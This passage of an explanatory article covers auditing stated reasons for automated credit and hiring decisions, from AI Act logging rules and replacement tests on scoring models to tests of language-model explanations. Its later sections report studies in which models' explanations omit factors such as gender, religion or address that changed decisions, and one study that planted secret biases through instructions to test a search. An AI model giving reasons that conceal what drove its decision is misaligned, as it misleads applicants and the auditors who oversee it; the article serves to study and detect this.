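The time the note was written matters because, as Brandes points out, a reader cannot tell an accurate record written later from a rationalisation. US courts apply a similar rule when they review government agencies, which may later elaborate on the reasons they gave when they acted but may not add new ones.

A replacement test on human reviewers needs a different design, because a reviewer who has read a file cannot forget it. The auditor can prepare two versions of a file that differ in one fact, randomly assign each reviewer one version, and compare the refusal rates. This can show whether the fact influences reviewers in general, but not whether it decided a particular case.

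### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will also require logs for high-risk systems, but not yet. A regulation signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86, the right to an explanation, keeps its original date of 2 August 2026, but the classification rules now apply later and the dispute described earlier remains open. Even if the right already applies, the duty to keep logs for checking an explanation starts 16 months after that date.

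*Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the system's provider and user. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A lender that records inputs, scores and errors could plausibly comply without storing the reason generator's version or the text of the letter.

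artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* covers companies that provide a system, and AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* covers those that use one. Both must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires. The phrase "under their control" could leave a gap when a lender uses a vendor's model and neither company holds the whole trace.

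The amended Act also exempts many older systems. If a lender puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only if the model's design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Technical standards might eventually supply the missing detail, but as of October 2026, the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), listed only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

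### Keeping enough without keeping everything

A full trace contains a lot of personal data. The GDPR requires companies to limit this data to what their purpose requires and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Cobbe and colleagues warn that detailed records could expose people if they leaked, and could attract police or surveillance agencies. Too many records can also make it harder for a reviewer to find the relevant ones.

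But a lender that deletes too much can no longer show that its reasons were true. Six months is short for a credit dispute. Regulation B generally requires US lenders to keep applications, the information used to evaluate them and the reasons given for 25 months. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender may lawfully delete the evidence before an applicant sues.

The tests are a sensible starting point for deciding what to keep. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) uses a similar approach, in which engineers first specify the explanations a system must support and then identify the minimum data needed for them. A lender doing this would keep the inputs its model used and could drop the hundreds of other fields in a credit file, except any that a policy rule or a reviewer had relied on.

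The lender can store the model, the rules and the phrase table once each and link them to every decision. These usually contain no personal data, but the reference group does. The specification in the previous section compares each refused applicant with 50 people who barely passed, and copying those people's financial details into every refusal record would spread their data through thousands of files. The lender can instead store the details once, in a protected snapshot with names removed, and record only which 50 entries each decision used.

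Storing a fingerprint of the applicant's inputs instead of the inputs themselves would protect privacy better, but it would prevent replay. Khatchadourian notes that a fingerprint can show that data has changed without revealing the original value. The fingerprint is still worth keeping after the bank deletes the data, because it could confirm that a copy from the applicant or the credit bureau is identical to the file the bank used.

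## Testing the reasons of a scoring model, step by step

With a complete trace and a fixed claim, an auditor can test the reasons by rerunning the scoring model with altered inputs. Each run takes a fraction of a second, so the auditor can try hundreds of replacement values for each factor and count how often the refusal turns into an approval.

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, worked out this method. They replace one factor with randomly drawn values, keep the rest of the record, and estimate the probability that the outcome changes:

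$$\text{reversal rate of factor } i=\Pr\bigl[c(x_{-i},u_i)\neq c(x)\bigr]$$

Here $c(x)$ is the decision on the applicant's real record $x$, $x_{-i}$ is that record without factor $i$, and $u_i$ is the replacement value.

Like independent replacement in SHAP, this distinguishes a factor the model uses from one that only correlates with that factor. Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company that uses a model to hire people based on their lifting ability, which correlates with gender. If an analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, the company hires as many women as before. If the analyst replaces their lifting ability instead, the company hires more women.

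In most of their work, the replacement values come from the whole dataset. The method also allows taking them from applicants who barely passed, as was done earlier for refusal letters.

Datta and colleagues also give a rule for the number of draws. An estimate will fall within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of draws exceeds $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. This number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. For a probability of 95 percent, a margin of 0.10 requires 185 draws and a margin of 0.05 requires 738.

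### The procedure

The claim under test and the numerical limits come from the specification above.

1. Replay the decision from the trace. If the recorded score does not come back, stop. No reason has failed at this point, but the lender cannot show that any of them is true.
2. Replace each named factor with the values of barely passing applicants, using one of those applicants at a time. A high reversal rate supports the reason. A low rate counts against it only provisionally, because an applicant with two serious problems may be refused whichever one the auditor removes. The reason is a false inclusion if, in most comparisons, replacing the factor never turns a refusal into an approval with a drop of at least 0.10 log-odds, even after the auditor has replaced up to three other factors.
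3. Replace all the named factors together. If most comparisons still end in refusal, the factors missing from the letter were enough to refuse the applicant. This is a warning of an omission, but it does not identify the missing factor.
4. Replace each unnamed factor. It is an omission if, in most comparisons, it can reverse the decision with no more help from other replacements than a named factor that passed. A named factor that failed is no use as a yardstick, because almost anything would match it.
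5. Replace pairs of factors that might act together or stand in for each other, such as the bankruptcy and the court judgment in the earlier example. This can rescue a named factor that seemed irrelevant by itself, and it can expose an unnamed one.
6. Compare the results with the wording of the letter. If it says "too many accounts" but the approvals come from replacement values with more accounts, the reason fails on direction even though the model did use the factor.

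Skipping steps 3 and 5 would leave many decisions unexplained. Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single replacement influenced the outcome.

The number of pairs limits step 5 only when a model has many factors. A model with 20 factors has 190 pairs, which takes 38,000 runs at 200 comparisons each, so the auditor can test them all. A model with 300 factors has 44,850 pairs, which takes almost nine million runs. In that case, the auditor can start with pairs that the model's trees often use together and pairs of inputs that record nearly the same thing.

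### One letter, tested

All the numbers in this example are invented. A bank refuses an applicant whose score is −2.50, which corresponds to a predicted default risk of 7.6 percent. The cut-off is −2.94, as before. The refusal letter gives two reasons: high utilization (the share of the card limit in use) and too many recent inquiries. It does not mention the applicant's type of employer, which the model also uses.

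Replay returns −2.50. To narrow the margin of error, the auditor then draws 200 applicants, instead of the 50 in the specification, from those who passed by no more than 0.3 log-odds. Each applicant supplies one replacement value for every factor. The standard error, which measures how much a rate would typically vary from draw to draw, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/200}$ for a reversal rate of $p$.

| Factor replaced | In the letter? | Reversals out of 200 | Rate | Standard error |
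|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | Yes | 148 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Inquiries | Yes | 6 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Utilization and inquiries together | Yes | 151 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Employer type | No | 92 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Age of credit file | No | 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Utilization and employer type together | One of them | 194 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Utilization is a supported reason. The rate of 0.74 means that the applicant would have passed with the utilization of about three in four of these barely passing applicants, not that utilization was responsible for 74 percent of the refusal. Most of the remaining quarter used nearly as much of their limits as this applicant did and passed because of something else in their files.

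Inquiries are a false inclusion. In the six reversals, the comparison applicant had not sought credit for two years, which counts strongly in an applicant's favor in this model. In the other 194 comparisons, replacing the inquiries lowered the log-odds by at most 0.05, and the auditor found the same after first replacing up to three other factors. Replacing inquiries along with utilization produced only three more approvals than replacing utilization alone.

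The specification's majority rule applies to the verdicts in the individual comparisons, so employer type can meet it even though its reversal rate is only 0.46. Replacing employer type alone reverses the decision in 92 of the 200 comparisons, so utilization cannot outrank it in those. In another 40, neither factor is enough alone, but replacing both reverses the decision in 34 of them, so the two factors rank equally in those 34. Employer type therefore matters at least as much as utilization in 126 comparisons, or 63 percent, and leaving it out is an omission.

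Leaving the age of the credit file out of the stated reasons does not count as an omission, although age reversed the decision more often than inquiries did. The standard for comparison is utilization, and in most comparisons more of the other factors had to change alongside the file's age than alongside utilization to change the decision.

The pair test can also show whether two factors interact. If $d$ is the average fall in log-odds after a replacement, the interaction is $d(\text{both})-d(\text{first})-d(\text{second})$. For utilization and employer type, the falls are 0.58 and 0.36 separately and 0.94 together, so the interaction is zero and the effects add up. In the earlier model where a missed payment counted for more alongside high card balances, the interaction is 2.19 − 1.50 − 1.09 = −0.40, because fixing one of those problems also removes part of the penalty for the other.

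The letter therefore contains one supported reason, one false inclusion and one omission, so it fails. A letter naming utilization and employer type would have passed. The auditor next checks whether the reason generator's lookup table is missing a phrase for employer type. The standard errors cover only random sampling variation, so an auditor who compared this applicant with a different kind of barely passing applicant could get rates that differ by much more than those errors suggest.

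### Controls

A high pass rate means little if the test would also have passed bad letters. Three controls help to rule this out.

The most direct check uses a model whose true factors the auditor already knows. The auditor writes a formula using a few of the lender's inputs, such as missed payments, utilization and income, and scores real applications with it. The lender's reason generator then produces reasons for the refusals. Any reason that cites an input outside the formula is false, because the formula did not use that input. The auditor can also plant false reasons in some of the letters to see whether the replacement test catches them.

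Sudjianto and Burakov made this kind of check in their simulation. The two leading factors under the trained model matched those under the true formula in 94.4 percent of positions, which suggests that training errors rarely changed the reasons. It does not show that Shapley shares are the right way to choose reasons, because both rankings used them. A control formula should also be about as complicated as the real model, ideally with an interaction and a duplicated input. Otherwise, a generator that passes the control may still fail on the real model.

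Another control replaces the lender's reasons with randomly chosen factors. If these pass the test nearly as often, the generator is adding little. Drawing evenly from the list of factors makes the control easy to beat, however, because a few factors account for most refusals. A lender that printed "high utilization" on every letter would do better than the random draw without looking at anyone's file. A better control gives each refused applicant the reasons from another refused applicant's letter. Suppose 80 percent of the real reasons pass, and 74 percent still pass after this shuffle (invented figures again). Matching reasons to people then adds only 6 percentage points, and most of the lender's success comes from giving common reasons.

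The last control checks whether the reasons depend on the model at all. It comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018), which tested methods for producing saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's answer. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, either all at once, cumulatively through the layers, or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. If a method describes what the model has learned, its map should change once that learning is gone.

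Some methods still gave much the same map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists guided backpropagation among the methods that turned out not to depend on the model's weights or its training data. The review also describes a companion test, which retrains the model on the same images with shuffled labels.

For a scorecard, the auditor can shuffle the multipliers among the factors. A model made of decision trees has no such multipliers, so it is easier to retrain it with the default records shuffled among the applicants. The auditor then generates reasons for the same people from the altered model and compares their ranking with the original one, for instance with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. This control would expose the program that copied its reasons from the credit bureau's key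 factors, because the bureau's list stays the same when the lender's model changes.

Passing the test shows only that the reasons respond to the model, so they may still be wrong. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task. In its experiments, guided backpropagation passed on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Credit data can cause the same problem. If an applicant resembles the comparison group in everything except utilization, utilization will be the top reason for almost any model that uses it. The reasons will then look suspiciously stable, though the cause is harmless.

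### Unrealistic records and correlated factors

Replacement tests, like independent replacement in SHAP, can create applicants who could not exist. Shanklin and colleagues list this as a known problem that can distort measurements of faithfulness. Each available remedy has drawbacks.

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Replace linked inputs as a group | Does not show which input in the group mattered |
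| Take replacement values only from approved applicants who resemble the refused one in other respects | Fewer comparisons, and replacement values closer to the applicant's own, so a true reason can look weak |
| Discard altered records that look unlike any real application | Someone has to choose the limit, and the discarded records may be the informative ones |
| Compare the applicant only with whole, real applicants | Cannot separate a factor from others that tend to accompany it |

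A sensible default is to group linked inputs, run the test on all the altered records, and then repeat it without the implausible ones.

In the worked example, suppose the auditor discards 60 of the 200 utilization records because they describe applicants who could not exist. If the refusal still reverses in 101 of the remaining 140, a rate of 0.72, the finding stands. If the rate had fallen to 0.10, the finding would have depended on the discarded records.

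Mixing records does not always make a model's scores less accurate. Sudjianto and Burakov compared their trained model's scores with the true risk. Its typical error was 0.24 to 0.27 log-odds on records that combined a refused applicant with an approved one, and 0.23 to 0.30 on the refused applicants' own records. However, they replaced whole groups of inputs, and in their simulation those groups were related only through three hidden traits. Combining real credit files can produce more kinds of inconsistency.

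Correlated inputs can also hide a true reason, as duplicate records of one missed payment do. A model with hundreds of inputs may spread the effect of card debt over a dozen of them, such as the current balance, the average balance and the highest balance in the past year. The auditor has to replace these inputs together, as a single factor, using the groups fixed before testing.

### The FinRegLab evaluation

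The CFPB told auto lenders to validate their methods for selecting reasons but did not prescribe a test in its published findings. FinRegLab's study with Stanford researchers is the closest thing to a worked example of such a test. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results.

The researchers used real US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and built four main models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, and two complex models with hundreds of inputs. They drew 3,000 applicants whose predicted default risk was above 10 percent and treated them as refused. Each tool had to identify the four inputs that drove each refusal. Six of the seven companies took part in the work on refusal notices, and five of them took part in this task. The researchers also added four open-source tools.

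Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests of what they call fidelity. The nearest-neighbour test looks for another real applicant with almost the same values on the four named inputs. If the model accepts that neighbour, something other than those four inputs must have mattered. The perturbation test moves each named input in the applicant's favour, usually by one standard deviation, and checks how far the predicted risk falls. Both tests compare the results for the named inputs with those for randomly chosen inputs.

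The table gives averages for tools that ranked inputs by SHAP values, counting only inputs that raised the predicted risk, and for tools that used LIME.

| Result | SHAP, risk-raising inputs only | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: neighbours accepted (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: applicants approved after the changes | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | 9% | 18% | 27% |
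| Logistic regression: applicants approved after the changes | 9% | 16% | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME was barely better than chance. It did much better on the logistic regression, where it beat SHAP on the perturbation test, perhaps because LIME fits a straight line and the logistic regression is close to one. A lender that validates a tool on its old scorecard therefore cannot assume that the tool will work on a more complex model.

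A small difference in settings also mattered. Some tools ranked inputs by the absolute size of their SHAP values, ignoring whether they helped or hurt the applicant, which can list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. With one of these tools, the complex models accepted 24 percent of the neighbours, compared with 6 percent for the worst of the tools that counted only risk-raising inputs.

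Approval rates could be low even if most of the reasons were true, because many of these applicants were far above the 10 percent limit, and four small changes were unlikely to get them approved in a model with hundreds of inputs. The neighbour test, by contrast, can pass a factor that the model never used. If people with many inquiries usually have missed payments too, their neighbours will also be refused, and inquiries will look like a good reason. Blattner and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing each named input with the one most correlated with it. In the complex models, the SHAP tools in the table always beat that comparison, while the LIME tools did so in 56 percent of cases.

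They also measured consistency, the number of the four inputs that two tools had in common for the same applicant and model. For the complex models, the average was 1.79 between two of the SHAP tools in the table and 0.31 between two LIME tools. For the logistic regression, the figures were 2.38 and 1.14. Sorting the inputs into broader categories by loan type and kind of information raised the SHAP figure for complex models only to 2.13. Two lenders with the same model and equally good tools could therefore give an applicant lists that differ in about half their reasons. Agreement between tools is also weak evidence of accuracy, because both can make the same mistake.

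The study could not test how lenders turn inputs into the phrases in their letters, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs. According to FinRegLab, the first version appeared in April 2022 and the update in July 2023. The vendors may have changed their products since then, so the results may be out of date.

A later simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov filled one of the gaps by supplying the known truth that FinRegLab lacked. But it tested the researchers' own code on artificial records, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of commercial tools.

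### Attribution size and the 2026 hiring audit

Reading off how much of a score an explanation method attributes to each factor, without making the replacements, can give badly misleading results, as an audit of hiring decisions from August 2026 shows. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) looked for individual decisions that sex, race or age had changed. Barach's method sets those characteristics to the values of the favoured group, scores the candidate again, and flags the decision if the outcome changes.

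Barach tested several ways of finding these decisions without looking at the outcome directly. The main test used census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a successful job application. Changing the protected characteristics reversed 8.0 percent of the decisions. The table shows how well each signal ranked the reversed decisions above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

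| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of the attribution that falls on protected characteristics | 0.265 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Closeness to the cut-off | 0.883 |
| Change in score after replacing the protected characteristics | 0.963 |

The share of attribution did worse than guessing because it ignores the cut-off. Suppose two invented candidates apply for a job with a pass mark of 50. The first scores 20, and protected characteristics make up 80 percent of the attribution, but replacing them raises the score only to 28. The second scores 48, and protected characteristics make up 10 percent of the attribution, but replacing them raises the score to 52. Only the second candidate's outcome changes, even though the first has the larger attribution share.

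Barach used the same replacement to measure the change in score and to define a changed decision, so the two were bound to agree closely, which makes the 0.963 less impressive. The audited system was also a logistic regression that Barach had trained, not a commercial hiring product. The failure of the attribution share is more informative, although it comes from a single dataset and model.

Barach's explanations need testing as well. In one worked case, a rejected candidate scored 28.1, and replacing the protected characteristics raised the score to 66.3. The explanation attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. These total 21.5, but the measured change is about 38, so a candidate who received only this list would see little more than half of the effect. The gap may arise because the itemised figures come from a linear approximation of the model.

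Reversal is the right test for Barach's question of whether bias changed the outcome. It would be too strict as the only test of a stated reason, because the candidate who scored 20 lost eight points to protected characteristics, and that loss may still have been a real ground for the rejection.

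## Testing the reasons a language model gives

A scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs, so an auditor can change one and know that the others are unchanged. A language model reads text, and anything in that text might affect its answer, including an applicant's name or the tone of a cover letter. It can also write convincing reasons for almost any outcome. The way to test those reasons depends on how the model is used. It may only write the letter explaining a scoring model's decision, or it may both make the decision and explain it.

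### When the language model only writes the letter

In this arrangement, the reason generator still selects the factors, and the language model turns them into sentences. The auditor tests the selection as before, then checks whether the text matches the generator's list of factors.

Suppose the list for one applicant contains card use of 94 percent and one missed payment. The language model writes, "Your balances are high for your income, and a recent missed payment suggests financial difficulty." Income was not on the list, but the applicant would reasonably believe it counted against them. If the bank's model doesn't use income, the sentence breaks Regulation B's accuracy rule.

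A letter passes if it meets four conditions:

- It includes every factor on the list.
- It gives no other factor as a reason.
- Its figures and directions match the list.
- Any advice in it concerns the factors on the list.

For thousands of letters, a second language model can extract the stated reasons and a program can compare them with the list. Arunkumar used an extractor of this kind on explanations of refusals under fixed rules. On 200 explanations that a person had also labelled, the extractor's labels led to the same verdict as the person's 95 percent of the time. In a separate check, though, the extractor missed a fact named word for word in 2 to 8 percent of the explanations. An auditor should therefore read the flagged letters, and some of the others, before reporting an error rate.

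If the language model sees the application as well as the list of reasons, the auditor can give it one applicant's file with another applicant's reasons. A model that only turns the listed reasons into prose will write up the wrong list. If the letter instead contains reasons that fit the file, the model is choosing reasons itself, and the lender's tests of its reason generator no longer apply to the letters.

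Relying on a model to work out the reasons for a decision is risky, even when it is given the decision. Arunkumar tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted an explanation as successful if changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal. For refusals with several reasons, Gemma-4-31B succeeded 97 percent of the time with the rules in the prompt and 58 percent without them. In the public housing cases, its success rate fell from 100 to 15 percent when the rules were removed.

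When given the rules, the strongest commercial models succeeded in 92 to 99 percent of these refusals. Their average fell to 84 percent when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Telling a model to name every rule that caused the refusal helped the weaker models, but most of the small ones then also cited more irrelevant facts. Three smaller models averaged 95 percent when the prompt contained all the reasons. Arunkumar studied rule systems, so the rates may differ for credit scores, but a lender's program should probably still give the language model the complete list of reasons and as little else as possible.

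### When the model decides and explains itself

When the language model makes the decision, nobody has a list of the true factors to compare with the letter. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it is a mistake to rely on the model's own explanation for them. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If someone asks it why it rejected a candidate, it runs again and predicts text that suits the question. It does not look up the weights, training data or internal activity that produced the rejection, so its explanation is another output with no special authority on how the first was produced.

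Asking for the decision and the explanation in one prompt does not solve this. The request for an explanation may change the decision, perhaps for the better, but the model still writes the explanation by predicting text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can affect the decision because the model reads it while producing the answer. However, the written reasoning can still leave out something in the file that affected both the reasoning and the answer.

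Sarkar shows that an explanation need not match the computation behind a decision, but not that the two are unrelated. The same weights process the same file when the model decides and when it explains, so a tendency to mark down short job tenures could produce both the rejection and a true explanation of it. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

Sarkar recommends that a system tell users it cannot explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. That could work in an office assistant, but a US lender couldn't send such a message instead of the reasons for a refusal, because Regulation B requires the lender to give the actual reasons. A lender that lets a language model decide therefore needs a way to find out what the decisions depend on.

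### Change a factor and compare both outputs

The replacement test also works on language models. The auditor changes a factor in the file, runs the model again, and checks the explanation as well as the decision.

| | The explanation gives the factor as a reason | The explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the factor changes the decision** | Supported reason | Possible omission |
| **Changing the factor does not change the decision** | Possible false inclusion | No conflict |

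Two cells are labeled only "possible" failures because, as with scoring models, factors can act together and an unnamed factor may have mattered less than the named ones.

Early experiments planted a factor in the task and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues built tasks designed to bias models' answers, and found that the explanations left out the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues hid a cue in questions for reasoning models and, when it influenced the answer, checked whether the model mentioned using it. Such tests can prove that a model leaves out influences, but only when the cue affects the answer. Newer models follow planted cues less often, so finding few omissions may only mean that the model ignored the cues.

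In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed factors that were already in the question. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job 100 times. It preferred the 26-year-old woman to the 54-year-old man in 74 percent of runs, and its explanations cited skills and age. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 percent of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender. In one explanation for the original question, the model credited the younger candidate with problem-solving skills, and after the swap it credited the older one with life experience.

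Matton and colleagues measure a factor's effect by how far the distribution of answers moves. If $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ on the original file $x$, and $x'$ is the file with the factor changed, the effect is

$$\text{effect}=\sum_{y}P(y\mid x')\,\ln\frac{P(y\mid x')}{P(y\mid x)}$$

averaged over the different changes tried. If the answers don't move, the effect is 0. In the nursing example, the older candidate's probability goes from 0.26 to 0.70 and the younger one's from 0.74 to 0.30. The effect of gender is therefore 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42.

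A factor's mention rate is the share of explanations that present it as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between mention rate and effect across all factors in a question. It is close to 1 if the model mostly cites the factors that matter and negative if it mostly cites the others. The main experiments used 30 questions about social situations and 30 from medical exams, with 50 answers to each version. The table gives the average scores, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

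| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical questions | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain, and all three models are now old. The results for individual factors are more useful to an auditor than the averages. One social question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, but always cited the tasks they were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. In a medical question, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it.

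A model with a higher score can also have the more serious problem. GPT-3.5 scored best on the social questions, yet its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o more often declined to choose when a question identified the people's social group, and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. An audit report should therefore name the factors missing from the explanations as well as give a score.

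Sometimes a model's explanation changes while its decision stays the same. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B rejected some New York applications whether the neighbourhood data came from a majority-Hispanic or a majority-White area. It cited collateral in 39.7 percent of these cases with the majority-Hispanic data and 25.4 percent with the majority-White data, although the loan-to-value ratio, the only direct measure of collateral in the file, was identical. Mistral-7B approved the two versions at almost the same rate, but in New York it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the majority-Hispanic version and 2.56 for the majority-White one. An audit that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference.

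### A hiring example with twenty pairs

In this invented example, a company uses a language model to decide whom to interview and to write the reasons for each rejection. The auditor suspects that the model penalises applicants who live far from the office. She makes two versions of each of 20 real applications, identical except that one has an address near the office and the other an address 50 kilometres away. She runs each version once, in a separate session, using the company's own prompt.

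| Nearby address | Distant address | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | Invited | 7 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 5 |
| Invited | Rejected | 7 |
| Rejected | Invited | 1 |

The decision changed in eight pairs, and in seven of them it went against the distant applicant. If the address made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. By the exact form of McNemar's test, the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to one, in either direction, would then be 18/256, or 7 percent. The result is suspicious but could be due to chance.

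Randomness is a bigger problem for the individual letters. Suppose the model would invite a borderline applicant 60 percent of the time, whatever the address. Two runs would then disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a single changed decision on such a file is almost no evidence that the address affected it.

The auditor therefore runs all 40 files 20 times each. In five of the seven pairs, the model invites the nearby applicant in at least 17 runs and the distant one in at most 4, so the address decided the outcome for these five applicants. In the other two pairs, and in the pair that went the opposite way, each version receives between 8 and 12 invitations, so the original difference was probably due to chance. The 12 unchanged pairs show no large difference either.

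Next she reads the five original rejections. Before starting, she wrote down what would count as mentioning the address: distance, commuting, relocation, or availability at short notice. One rejection mentions relocation. The other four give "limited leadership experience" as the reason and do not refer to the address, so they omit a factor that decided the case.

She also reads the explanations for the nearby versions of those four files. Three praise the applicant's "solid leadership experience", although the work history is the same. This suggests that the stated reason is false but doesn't prove it, so she adds two years of team leadership to each distant version and runs it 20 times. One applicant now receives 15 invitations, so lack of leadership experience was a real reason for that rejection, even though the letter omitted the address. The other three still receive at most 4. If changing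 other weaknesses alongside leadership makes no difference either, those three letters contain a false inclusion as well as an omission.

If the model invites a borderline applicant in 11 runs out of 20, the weaknesses in the file may explain why the case was close, but chance explains why this run ended in a rejection. A letter that gives only the weaknesses omits the role of chance. The company could avoid this problem by running the model several times and taking the majority decision, or by sending close cases to a person.

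Real experiments have found the same pattern as the four silent letters. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés to signal race and gender. In a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, changing the name changed the decision for 63 résumés. They found no acknowledgement of race or gender in the model's reasoning for any of those résumés.

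Their study also shows why the auditor should use the company's own prompt. With a short prompt and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. For three commercial models, asking for reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 percent. A result from one prompt may not hold for another, so the company should repeat the audit whenever it rewrites the prompt.

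### Search for factors that nobody suspected

The auditor in the example already suspected the address. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that affect a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning. The search has five steps:

1. Sort the files into groups of similar ones and take a few examples from each.
2. Ask a language model which factors in these examples might affect the decision. It sees the files but not the decisions, so the results cannot steer its guesses.
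3. For each factor, have a language model write two versions of many files, one with the factor strengthened and one with it weakened or removed.
4. Run the model under test on both versions and apply McNemar's test to the changed decisions. The more factors the search tests, the stronger the evidence it requires for each, because some would otherwise pass by luck.
5. Read the reasoning in the changed pairs, and drop any factor that the model cites in more than 30 percent of them.

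Researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Their search found effects of gender and race that others had previously found by hand, as well as some effects that few auditors would have thought to test. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 percentage points more often when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points more often when the tone was formal. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish-speaking job applicants by 4.0 points, though the job description included no language requirement.

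The explanations could be persuasive. Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

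To check the search, the researchers gave a model secret instructions to favour or penalise certain factors. The search found 85 percent of these biases and identified the direction of each one correctly. When the model stated its bias openly, the search correctly left the factor off its list every time. The reading step, in which a language model judged whether the reasoning cited a factor, was less reliable. Its judgments matched those of human readers on 84 percent of samples, though the humans did not always agree with each other.

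An auditor of refusal letters would need to change two settings. The 30 percent limit suits a search for factors that a model habitually hides. But if a model cites an influential factor in 40 percent of the changed cases, the search drops that factor, and applicants in the other 60 percent still get letters that omit it. The researchers also count a dismissal, such as "religion is not a factor here", as a mention. In a letter, that sentence would be a false statement about the decision, so the auditor should record it separately.

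The search can miss factors that matter, because it tests only those the language model suggests in step 2 and its strict statistics overlook small effects. Most of the effects it does find are small. If religion changes 4 percent of decisions, it did not affect the decisions in most of the letters, so the auditor still has to test individual cases before calling any one letter false.

### See whether the explanation predicts other decisions

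If a model rejects an applicant "because of three short jobs in two years", a reader should expect it to accept a similar applicant with one long job. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a test. One model answers a question and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, sees that answer and a similar case, and predicts what the first model will decide. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

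$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 percent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases covered health, income, staff turnover, marketing and moral dilemmas, and all but the moral dilemmas came from real data. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Explanations helped for every model, with gains between 11 and 37 percent. Averaged across models, the gain was largest for diabetes cases (42.8 percent) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0 percent).

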